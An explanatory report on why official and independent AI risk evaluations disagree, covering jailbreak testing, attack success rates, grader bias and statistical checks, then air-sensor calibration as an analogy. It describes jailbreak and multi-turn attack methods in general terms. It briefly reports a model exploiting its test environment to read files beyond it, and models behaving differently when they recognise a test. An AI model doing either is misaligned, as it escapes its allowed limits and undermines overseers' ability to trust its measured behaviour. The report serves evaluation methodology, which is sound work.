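# Reconciling official and independent measurements of AI system risk

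## Who measures the risks of AI systems, and how often their results conflict

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or of what it will do when a user asks. Risk evaluations mostly concern large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products. A capability test shows whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. A safeguard test shows whether the model refuses when someone asks for dangerous help. Developers run both kinds of test on their own models. Government institutes, universities, security firms, campaign groups and ordinary users also run them, and the results often differ.

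A developer's own report and a government body's test are official in the sense that a regulator would rely on them by default. Results from anyone else are independent. Writers on AI testing more often use "third party", which covers everyone outside the developer, including government institutes, so a "third-party" test may be either official or independent.

### One test from prompt to score

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did so within weeks. One test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is small enough to follow in full.

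The testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, including building exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Each request explicitly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have honest uses, such as when defenders attack their own systems to find holes. CAISI keeps this benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) private, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the requests.

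They then ran the model on CAISI's own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to serve to customers and with the settings Z.ai recommends. To check the set-up, they reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two other benchmarks. They sent each request as a single message, first on its own and then inside a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing. The testers tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model.

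Work of this kind is called elicitation, which is the effort a tester makes to draw out what a model can do, including the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. It has no natural stopping point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, also fine-tunes models (gives them extra training on the subject of the test) and builds software that lets them use files or the internet. Even so, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute's elicitation fell far short of the most a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

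Next, a person or a model has to grade whether each answer counts as help. CAISI used other language models as graders. Model graders make mistakes, so AISI gives its own graders marking guides written by subject experts and calibrates the graders against human experts' scores. The headline score in the CAISI test is the share of answers that the graders marked "fully compliant". The testers also counted how many keywords relevant to the request each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful. The best jailbreak tended to lower that count for GLM-5.2.

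The score was low with or without a jailbreak. The measurand, the exact quantity that a test is meant to measure, was the share of 30 openly malicious, single-message requests that GLM-5.2 answered in full, according to a model grader. The test used a compressed copy of the model with no extra filters around it. Whether GLM-5.2 will help a hacker is a much wider question, and CAISI got a very different result when it tested another part of it. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that gives a model up to 300 turns to build a working attack from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. These tasks have no overtly malicious framing, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

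According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, independent testing of the same model by the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was set. This appears to directly contradict CAISI's result on its 30 requests but agree with the result on the ten ExploitBench tasks. The biology findings still differ somewhat, because CAISI found that the model held back on some sensitive questions, though on fewer than American models did. Even that may not be a true conflict, since the two groups used different questions.

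### The measurers and their access

Developers have the most information about their models, including the weights, the training data, unreleased versions and records of how people use them. They publish their results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. In a typical entry, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) that the model responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, give or take 0.29 points. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, where safety instructions precede every conversation, than through the bare programming interface (API) that other companies build on. A developer's figure for a single model therefore depends on which product the developer tested. Developers also choose the tests. At a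 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves.

Government institutes also measure these risks. Britain's AISI dates from 2023 and, by the count in its trends report, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable models of their time. Developers give these institutes versions of their models that the public cannot get. CAISI, the American institute, compared capabilities using copies of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which some safety filters were disabled and models could reach the open internet. The two institutes sometimes work together. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment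 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they found that the open-weight model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

Government testing varies a good deal in depth. AISI has described three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, a middle tier with some manual work, and a top tier of several weeks in which experts probe the model by hand and may also measure how much it helps human volunteers. A worrying result in one tier leads to testing in the next. The institute warned against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone. Government bodies other than specialist institutes also test models. Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that in November 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, got detailed attack plans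 from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Contracted evaluators are firms that test models under an arrangement with the developer. One of them, Irregular, specialises in hacking ability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, Irregular set OpenAI's model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for its predecessor. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" grade. Some contracted evaluators' findings reach the public only through the developer. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files beyond it. Anthropic itself rated the incident as low in severity.

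Everyone else mostly has the same access to the models as a paying customer. *A Safety Report* (2026), by Ma, Wang and colleagues in a university team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested seven models using standard benchmarks, documented jailbreaks and prompts in 18 languages. The models did well on the standard benchmarks, but under attack the worst-case share of safe answers fell below 6%.

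Security firms can test a model with little time and equipment. Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool, ran the attacks for its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* through the API in about half an hour on a laptop, with the model's reasoning turned off. A longer study by Cisco, which also sells security products, found that results for eight of the 15 models it tested differed by more than 15 percentage points depending on the way of interacting with the model.

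Users also measure AI systems, in two ways. On Chatbot Arena, they compare answers from competing models and vote for the one they prefer. The resulting ranking reflects their preferences and provides little evidence about harm. Other users report particular flaws, sometimes for a reward (a "bug bounty"). One working jailbreak proves that a vulnerability exists, but not how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. The channels for such reports were poor when the 2024 workshop met. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the audience that he had no settled procedure for disclosing a flaw in an AI model beyond writing a paper and posting it. Stanford HAI reported that the speakers widely agreed that outside testers needed better legal protection.

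Specialists sort access into levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, and white-box access opens up its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs, the right to retrain the model, and "helpful-only" versions that do not refuse requests. The boundaries are not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the model's written reasoning under grey-box access and helpful-only versions under outside-the-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) allows both at the black-box level. Both papers agree that in practice outsiders get the access the developer chooses to give, which is often only the API.

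The access a tester needs depends on the question. A tester who has only the public product cannot easily find out what the model is capable of, because the product's guardrails hide some of its capabilities. *Expanding External Access* points out that limits on the number of queries may also leave too few results for sound statistics. But the public product is the right thing to test when the question is what a stranger with an account can extract today, which a government institute does not measure when it tests a version without filters.

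Most of these differences disappear with an open-weight model. At least five organizations had evaluated GLM-5.2 by the end of the summer, which is true of very few models. They include Z.ai, CAISI, SaferAI, Britain's AISI and Irregular. AISI reports that it ran the model through its own hacking tests, and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested a self-hosted copy on three sets of challenges.

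### How often the results conflict

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count. It combines public test scores in one database, which by June 2026 held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The team's software collected scores from public ranking tables, the output of common testing programs and volunteers, then tried to match the different names people use for the same model or benchmark.

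Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the public record, 98.2% had a score from only one party. Because there is rarely a second score to compare, the scarcity of visible conflicts provides very little evidence about how reliable the scores are.

Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark by the same metric (the scoring rule, such as the percentage of correct answers), the researchers took the gap between the highest score and the lowest. They flagged the group if that gap exceeded 5% of the metric's full range:

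(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05

On a scale from 0 to 100, this means a difference of more than five points, so scores of 80 and 86 are flagged. Of the 181 groups, 94 (51.9%) exceeded this threshold.

The 181 groups are a small fraction of the database, so this result does not show that half of all AI test results conflict. In the same data, roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party, and Reuel and colleagues found a divergence in only 7.2% of them. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 166 models had scores from two or more organisations, and only six showed a gap above the threshold.

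The threshold is also the same for every metric and ignores sampling error, the chance variation that comes from using a limited number of items. On a benchmark of 30 items, like CAISI's hacking requests, each item is worth 3.3 points, so a chance difference in two answers is enough to raise a flag.

Some of the flagged gaps are too large to be explained by chance. Three organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. The Llama gap may partly reflect a matching error, because Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes. In a check on 200 samples of each type, the software matched 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that wrong matches could inflate the number of conflicts.

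Readers usually cannot tell why two scores differ, because the published record omits basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of cases. On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the settings and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

Most scores in the database measure ability (mathematics, coding, general knowledge) rather than harm. Safety is one of 18 benchmark categories, so the audit is only indirect evidence about disagreements over risk. It does suggest that scores reported by the developer alone are especially rare in safety, where they made up 0.8% of results, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found a similar pattern. Of 248 sources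 published after a model's release, 211 were entirely by third parties and 17 entirely by developers. Developers do report on safety, but partly using their own tests, such as Anthropic's harmless response rate. Outsiders can't run these tests, so there are no independent scores to compare with the developers' results.

Developers could close part of this gap by publishing outside tests alongside their own, but few makers of open-weight models do. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found any third-party evaluation in only eight. The criterion was lenient, and the report on Mistral 7B met it by mentioning an independent human evaluation. The sample reaches back to 2020 and leaves out closed models like Claude and GPT, whose system cards do describe some outside testing. Language models coded the reports, and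 a script confirmed that their quotations were real. No human has yet checked the coding, though the two main coding models agreed well on this item. In 22 of the 40 reports, some or all of the scores for rival models came from other people's reports, so two documents that agree on a figure may be reporting the same measurement.

### The regulator's question

A regulator will often have a single result, and sometimes two that conflict. Even official results can conflict. Z.ai placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2 between that of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark it had kept private. It is harder to reconcile an independent finding of danger with an official finding of safety, such as a university's score of 6% under attack and a developer's score of 98% on plain requests. Someone has to work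 out whether the two figures measure the same quantity and, if they do, which is more accurate. Someone must then decide what action the finding can justify, since evidence good enough for a letter asking the developer to explain may be far too weak for an order to withdraw a product.

Air-quality agencies faced a similar problem when thousands of households and community groups bought cheap pollution sensors whose readings disagreed with those of the official monitors. The agencies made the sensors useful by running them next to official monitors, fitting formulas to correct their errors and grading the data according to the decisions it could support. Their approach shows how a public authority can use measurements it did not make and does not fully trust. AI testers could find it harder to follow, because they may lack a reference measurement that everybody accepts as the standard for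 checking the rest, which the agencies had from the start. A model's score depends on the prompt, the product and the grader, whereas the mass of fine particles in a cubic metre of air is the same whoever samples it.

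## Why two tests of the same AI system give different results

Two test results conflict only if they estimate the same quantity and differ by more than measurement error can explain. A developer's finding that a model responds safely to 98% of plain requests and a university's finding that it responds safely to 6% under attack may both be right, because they measure different quantities. If two groups each send a model 100 similar requests, and one gets five harmful answers while the other gets eight, their results don't conflict either, because chance often produces a gap that small.

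In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when two attack success rates can meaningfully be compared. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to get harmful output that a grader counts as successful. They treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no definite value until someone states what counts as success, which harmful requests the test represents and what the attacker may do. They liken a mismatch in these choices to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Doctors would dismiss such a trial, but similar mismatches are common in published AI tests.

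The gap between two results can be split into parts:

gap between results = gap between measurands + gap between biases + chance

Bias is error that shifts results in one direction and does not shrink with more samples. If both tests measure the same quantity and their results differ by more than chance can explain, at least one of the tests must be biased.

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a harm rate depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the testers drew their samples.

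### The model version and its safeguards

Two groups can test different models under the same name. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name that OpenAI can point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

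Some changes to an AI system are public. Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 since 8 October 2026, and a tester who knows this can allow for it. But *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) also describes changes to how OpenAI serves a model that otherwise stays the same. These could have altered GPT-4.1 between two rounds of a fairness audit without any dated notice.

Test results also depend on which product is used to reach the model. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the ordinary chat window, within seconds of each other. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding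 publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API prompts did not reliably close the gap. Companies do not generally disclose which exact model answers in the chat window, so part of the difference may come from the model version.

The API does not always err in the same direction, so a regulator cannot correct for it with a standard discount. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared long conversations through the API and in the chat window, and found nearly twice as much negative behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API. The chat version referred users to help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction.

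A single setting can have a larger effect than any of these. When Cisco turned on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which has the model work through a problem before answering, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell from 88.30% to 43.47%.

### The question

That figure comes from a report of May 2026 in which Cisco tested 15 closed models in two ways. In the single-turn test, each model gave one answer to each of 2,006 prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Attack success ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. Six of the models show how the results moved:

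| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast have almost the same score in the single-turn test but are at opposite ends of the range in the multi-turn test. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different things, but anyone who saw only one would badly misjudge how the models compare. Neither test estimates how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, because Cisco's team chose many of the prompts because they tend to succeed, and tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product may add.

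Cisco gives 95% intervals that treat every attack as a separate trial. The 6,986 multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, and attacks within a conversation may well succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than these intervals. This hardly matters for a shift of 55 points, but it could matter when comparing models with similar results.

### Elicitation and computing budget

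A model may fail a task because it ran out of tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. Testers usually cap the number of tokens because each one costs money. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the caps on up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the new caps were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones.

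Larger token budgets greatly improved results on some hacking tests. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best recent models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14 hours. Larger budgets did not help on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

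Whether a low budget is an error depends on the measurand. If a regulator wants to know what a model does within 2.5 million tokens, the lower figure is correct. If the question is what a well-funded attacker could do with it, the same figure is biased downwards. (Bias can also come from a model that recognises a test and behaves differently, which a larger budget does not fix.)

The number of attempts works in a similar way. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer in *k* attempts is:

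1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The formula gives 9.6% when *p* is 2% and there are five attempts. It assumes every request is equally likely to succeed. If the 2% comes from a few requests that always work while the rest never do, five attempts still give 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the rule for combining attempts as part of the definition of what a test measures.

Testers can also limit a model by accident. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions and 10 models. One benchmark, SecEval, allowed five tokens per answer. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3%, because letters in the error messages happened to match some correct answers. With the limit at 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. On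 another benchmark, the script cut off each answer at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced before answering. Fixing this and allowing enough room for the model's reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points.

Someone who saw only the 0.3% score might conclude that GPT-5.4 knew almost nothing about computer security. Errors like this are especially bad in a capability test because a broken test and a harmless model both produce a low score.

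### The grader and the scoring rule

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the answers, so the whole spread came from the other 112.

Two of the graders even disagreed about which model was safer. One put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, while the other put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the second gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The first grader missed many fake news stories and fake reviews from Llama 3. The second wrongly flagged refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The study's first author, the only human reader, found little difference between the models, at 4.2% and 5.0%, but one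 person's labels are not a firm standard either.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as harm. Some graders count any answer that is not a refusal, while others count only answers that could plausibly hurt someone, so they measure different things. Flagging a refusal as harmful, however, is a mistake rather than a different definition of harm. The cutoff also matters. When Wan and colleagues had a model score harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

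Newer graders also differ. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o classified 12.1% of 190 answers as complying with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 classified 4.7% that way. In all 14 cases where they disagreed about compliance, GPT-4o counted the answer as compliant and GPT-5.2 did not. Random mistakes would have gone in both directions, so this looks like bias in one grader or a difference in their standards.

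Even when questions have a right answer, a system's score depends on the scoring rule. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark produced three scores for the same answers, with none marked as the main score. A security model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its answers had to match the key exactly and 80.0% when they only had to begin correctly. On another task, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were right, and the scoring script ignored the other 998 questions, so it reported 100%.

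These are extreme cases. The median effect of changing the program that extracts answers was only 1.3 points among the models it affected. But when Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with one consistent set-up, nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

An answer key can also change after a test. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) re-scored the same stored answers from two text-analysis models against a corrected key. On one measure, the model that had been clearly ahead ended up very slightly behind, which was statistically a tie.

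### Chance variation between runs

Language models can answer the same request differently each time. Testers often set the temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but some variation remains. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic. This can lead the model to pick a different word, which then changes the rest of the answer. In repeated runs of one refusal test, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of answers were identical and that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped, though the flips nearly cancelled out in the total.

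Other tests are noisier:

- *WatchPoint* (2026) reports two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero, in which 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail.
- Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put questions about bias and safety to ChatGPT three times each. Under some conditions the answers were inconsistent on up to 21% of the questions.
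- Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, reported in October 2026 that a model grader changed its mind on 16.2% of items when it saw them again. In a related benchmark by the same group, the measured difference between two set-ups varied by a median of 14.4 points across identical re-runs, and by 32.7 points at worst.

The last set of figures comes from business software tasks, so it may not carry over to safety tests, but the rule that Grynets and colleagues drew from it is still useful. They count a difference between two systems only if it is larger than the two systems' ranges of repeated scores added together, plus a margin. This requires repeated runs, which many testers don't do.

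Results can also differ by chance when the tests use few questions. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference in accuracy. For harmful answers, a difference of that size would be about 2% versus 6%. Two groups using separate sets of questions would each need roughly twice as many.

### The choice of which results to publish

Testers usually have more results than they publish. Cisco's report contains a mild example. Among topics with at least 50 multi-turn attacks, success rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. Cisco's chart includes only the topics with the highest rates, so its lowest bar is 41.33%. The caption explains the omission, but people often copy charts without their captions.

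Selective publication can make chance differences between test results look like a real conflict. Suppose ten teams test the same model in the same way and without error, using 200 requests each, and the true rate of harmful answers is 5%. The highest of the ten results will average about 7.5%, and the lowest a little under 3%. If a critic publishes the highest and the developer publishes the lowest, the gap will typically be just large enough to pass a standard test of statistical significance.

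### A worked example: 2% against 9%

Suppose a developer sends 500 requests to its model and finds 10 harmful answers, or 2%. A university sends 200 requests to what it believes is the same model and finds 18, or 9%. Gaps of this size are fairly common.

The standard error of the difference measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if both groups repeated their tests with fresh requests. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ from samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂, it is:

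SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

SE = √[(0.02 × 0.98)/500 + (0.09 × 0.91)/200] ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The gap of 7 points is about 3.3 times its standard error of 2.1 points (*z* ≈ 3.3). If the two true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear only about once in a thousand pairs of tests, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 95% interval for the gap is 7 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or about 3 to 11 points.

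Nearly all of the uncertainty in the difference between the two results comes from the university's smaller sample. If the developer tested another 5,000 requests, the standard error would only fall from 2.1 points to 2.0. With a much smaller sample, the university's test would have shown very little. Two harmful answers out of 22 is also 9%, but the interval for the difference would run from about −5 to 19 points.

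The calculation assumes the answers are independent. Suppose the university had used 20 requests and sent each one ten times. Answers to the same request tend to be similar, and if the correlation between them were 0.5, the 200 answers would contain about as much information as 36 independent ones. *z* would drop to about 1.5, and chance would again be a reasonable explanation. So a regulator needs to know both the number of different requests and the number of answers.

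Even when *z* really is 3.3, it doesn't say who is right. All of these stories fit the same numbers:

- Both are right, because the developer made one attempt per request and the university made five and counted any success.
- Both are right, because the developer updated the model between the two tests.
- The developer is wrong, because its grader misses more than three-quarters of the harmful answers.
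- The university is wrong, because its grader flags about one harmless answer in 14. (Testers can sometimes correct for this if they know the grader's error rates.)

If both groups tested ten times as many requests in the same way, *z* would rise to about 10, but the regulator still would not know which of these causes explained the difference.

### What to check first

It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the two reports, and to pay for new tests last.

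1. Compare the model version, product, date and safeguards. *Silent Updates* (2026) has a good list of questions for this, including whether the developer's documents name the exact version it tested and whether it repeated the safety test after an update. This may take an hour, and it can end the dispute.
2. Compare the requests, the definition of a harmful answer, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Published reports often leave these out, so the regulator may have to ask.
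3. Calculate the standard error and *z* from the published counts, which takes minutes. If chance could explain the gap, there is no conflict to resolve yet.
4. Ask both groups for all their runs, including the ones they didn't publish. This costs little more than a letter, although the regulator may have no way to tell whether the reply is complete.
5. Have each group grade the other's stored answers. No one needs to query the model again, and since the answers stay fixed, any change in the score must come from the grading. In the example there are only 700 answers. Experts could read the ones on which the graders disagree, which were about 11% of the total for Wan and colleagues, plus a sample of the rest.
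6. Ask both groups to repeat their tests on the same version in the same week, and then to swap requests. They should also try a system whose result they already know. Grynets and colleagues found that an empty output beat their real database-migration agent on every headline measure they had published until then, which showed that the measures were faulty.
7. Raise the elicitation budget until the score stops rising. This is likely to be the most expensive check, since AISI's hardest tasks took tens of millions of tokens per attempt. If the score stays low, the testers should run the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to see whether it would have found anything.

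A regulator could do the first four in a few days without using the model. If the gap remains after all seven, the conflict is probably real and at least one of the tests is biased. Someone would then need a reference measurement to find out which.

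## How cheap air sensors were calibrated against official monitors

The PurpleAir is the best-documented cheap air sensor, an outdoor model that cost $230 to $260 when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied it. By 2023, the area around Puget Sound in Washington State had more than 700 of them, compared with about 15 official monitors. Uncorrected PurpleAir sensors read about 40% too high in most of the country.

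### How the two instruments work

Fine-particle pollution, or PM2.5, consists of airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres across and is measured in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). Its sources include wildfires, vehicles, power plants and wood stoves, and people exposed to more of it die at higher rates. The EPA's limits are 9 µg/m³ averaged over a year and 35 µg/m³ over 24 hours.

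The official reference method draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and technicians then weigh the particles on it. Agencies also use automatic hourly monitors that the EPA has approved as equivalent. Some of these measure how much beta radiation the collected particles absorb. Others measure how much light the particles scatter, but they dry the air or control its humidity first.

A PurpleAir also relies on scattered light. A small fan draws air past a laser, a detector picks up the light that the particles scatter, and software turns the signal into an estimate of their mass. The software has to assume the particles' size and composition, because the same mass can scatter very different amounts of light depending on both. Plantower, which makes the laser units, calibrates them on the outdoor air of several Chinese cities but has not made the exact conversion public.

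Humidity biases the sensor's estimate. *Improvement of Surface PM2.5 Diurnal Variation Simulations in East Africa* notes that particles in damp air take up water, grow and scatter more light. The sensor therefore partly measures water. Heat from the electronics dries the particles a little, but not enough to remove the bias.

The type of particle can matter even more. *An evaluation of the U.S. EPA's correction equation for PurpleAir sensor data* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) cites laboratory tests in which the laser unit read 2.5 times the true mass of wood smoke but only 0.23 times the true mass of an oil mist. The mist's particles were about seven times as wide as the smoke's.

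### Collocation and cleaning

To measure these errors outdoors, the EPA ran sensors beside official monitors so that both sampled the same air, a method called collocation. For *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data* (Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements, 2021), the EPA sent sensors to some monitoring stations, and state, local and tribal agencies shared data from sensors they already ran. The team also searched for public sensors within 50 metres of an official station, but used one only if the local agency confirmed its location, because owners sometimes move house without updating the map, take the sensor indoors, or give a false location for privacy. The resulting dataset covered 53 sensors at 39 sites in 16 states, from September 2017 to January 2020.

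More than half of the paired readings came from Iowa, so a formula fitted to all of them would mostly have reflected conditions in Iowa. The team cut Iowa's share to match California's, keeping the days with heavy pollution. After this cut, the two states still supplied 58% of the data.

The reference monitors also had errors. The team found comparisons with the filter method for 24 of the 46 automatic monitors, and ten of those 24 read more than 10% too high, the worst by 30%. The team kept them because agencies use these monitors for regulation and dropping them would have made the data less diverse. This seems to have done little harm, since the slopes differed by less than 10% when the team fitted the formula separately to filter measurements and to automatic monitors.

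Each PurpleAir contains two identical laser units, called channels, which take turns sampling for ten seconds. If the channels disagree, at least one is wrong, perhaps because a spider has got inside. The team dropped a day's reading if the channels differed by more than 5 µg/m³ and by more than 61% of their average. Using either limit alone would have discarded good data. Readings of 3 and 6 µg/m³ differ by 67% of their average, which is common in clean air and harmless. Readings of 60 and 70 µg/m³ exceed the 5 µg/m³ limit but differ by only 15%. The rule keeps both pairs and drops a pair such as 20 and 60 µg/m³, which exceeds both limits.

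The rule removed 2.1% of the data. The team also discarded three sensors whose channels still disagreed badly afterwards. Ten of the 53 sensors had looked poor on an older test, which measured the correlation between channels over the whole record. For six of those ten, removing a few per cent of the readings raised the correlation from below 0.7 to about 0.98, so most of the ten had given bad readings on only a few days.

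### Choosing a formula

Barkjohn and colleagues compared seven formulas. The simplest was a straight line relating the sensor's reading to the official one. Another added relative humidity, and the most complicated had 15 terms for pollution, humidity, temperature, dew point and their products. All seven used only data that a PurpleAir sensor records, so that the correction would also work far from any weather station.

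A formula with more terms nearly always fits the data used to build it better, so the team tested the formulas on data they had held back. In one test, they fitted each formula on 15 of the 16 states and predicted the readings in the remaining one, repeating this for every state. In another, they divided the record into 30 periods of about four weeks and withheld three at a time.

On the full data, the 15-term formula had a slightly smaller error than the one with humidity alone, at 2.42 against 2.52 µg/m³. On the withheld states the more complicated formulas did no better. Their coefficients also moved around depending on which data the team left out, which suggests that a single state or a short period was driving some of them. The straight line by itself removed the average bias, and adding humidity cut the typical error by a further 0.3 to 0.4 µg/m³. The team therefore chose:

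PM2.5 = 0.524 × raw − 0.0862 × humidity + 5.75

Here "raw" is the average of the two channels in µg/m³, and humidity is the relative humidity in per cent, as measured inside the sensor. (A PurpleAir gives two versions of its reading. The formula uses the one labelled cf_1, which is the same as the other up to about 25 µg/m³ and higher above that. The 40% figure for the bias refers to the lower version, which PurpleAir's own map displayed.)

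The formula roughly halves the raw reading, subtracts a little for humidity and adds a constant. Rearranged, it implies that each extra microgram of real pollution raises the raw reading by about 1.9, and ten extra percentage points of humidity raise it by about 1.6.

The correction cut the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, from 8 to 3 µg/m³. An error of 3 is still sizeable when the official monitors averaged only 9, so a corrected PurpleAir sensor is poor at distinguishing 7 from 9 µg/m³.

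Local formulas did worse on the national data. An Oregon agency's formula, fitted to winter wood smoke, gave values that were 34% too low on average, and one from Salt Lake City gave values that were 51% too high.

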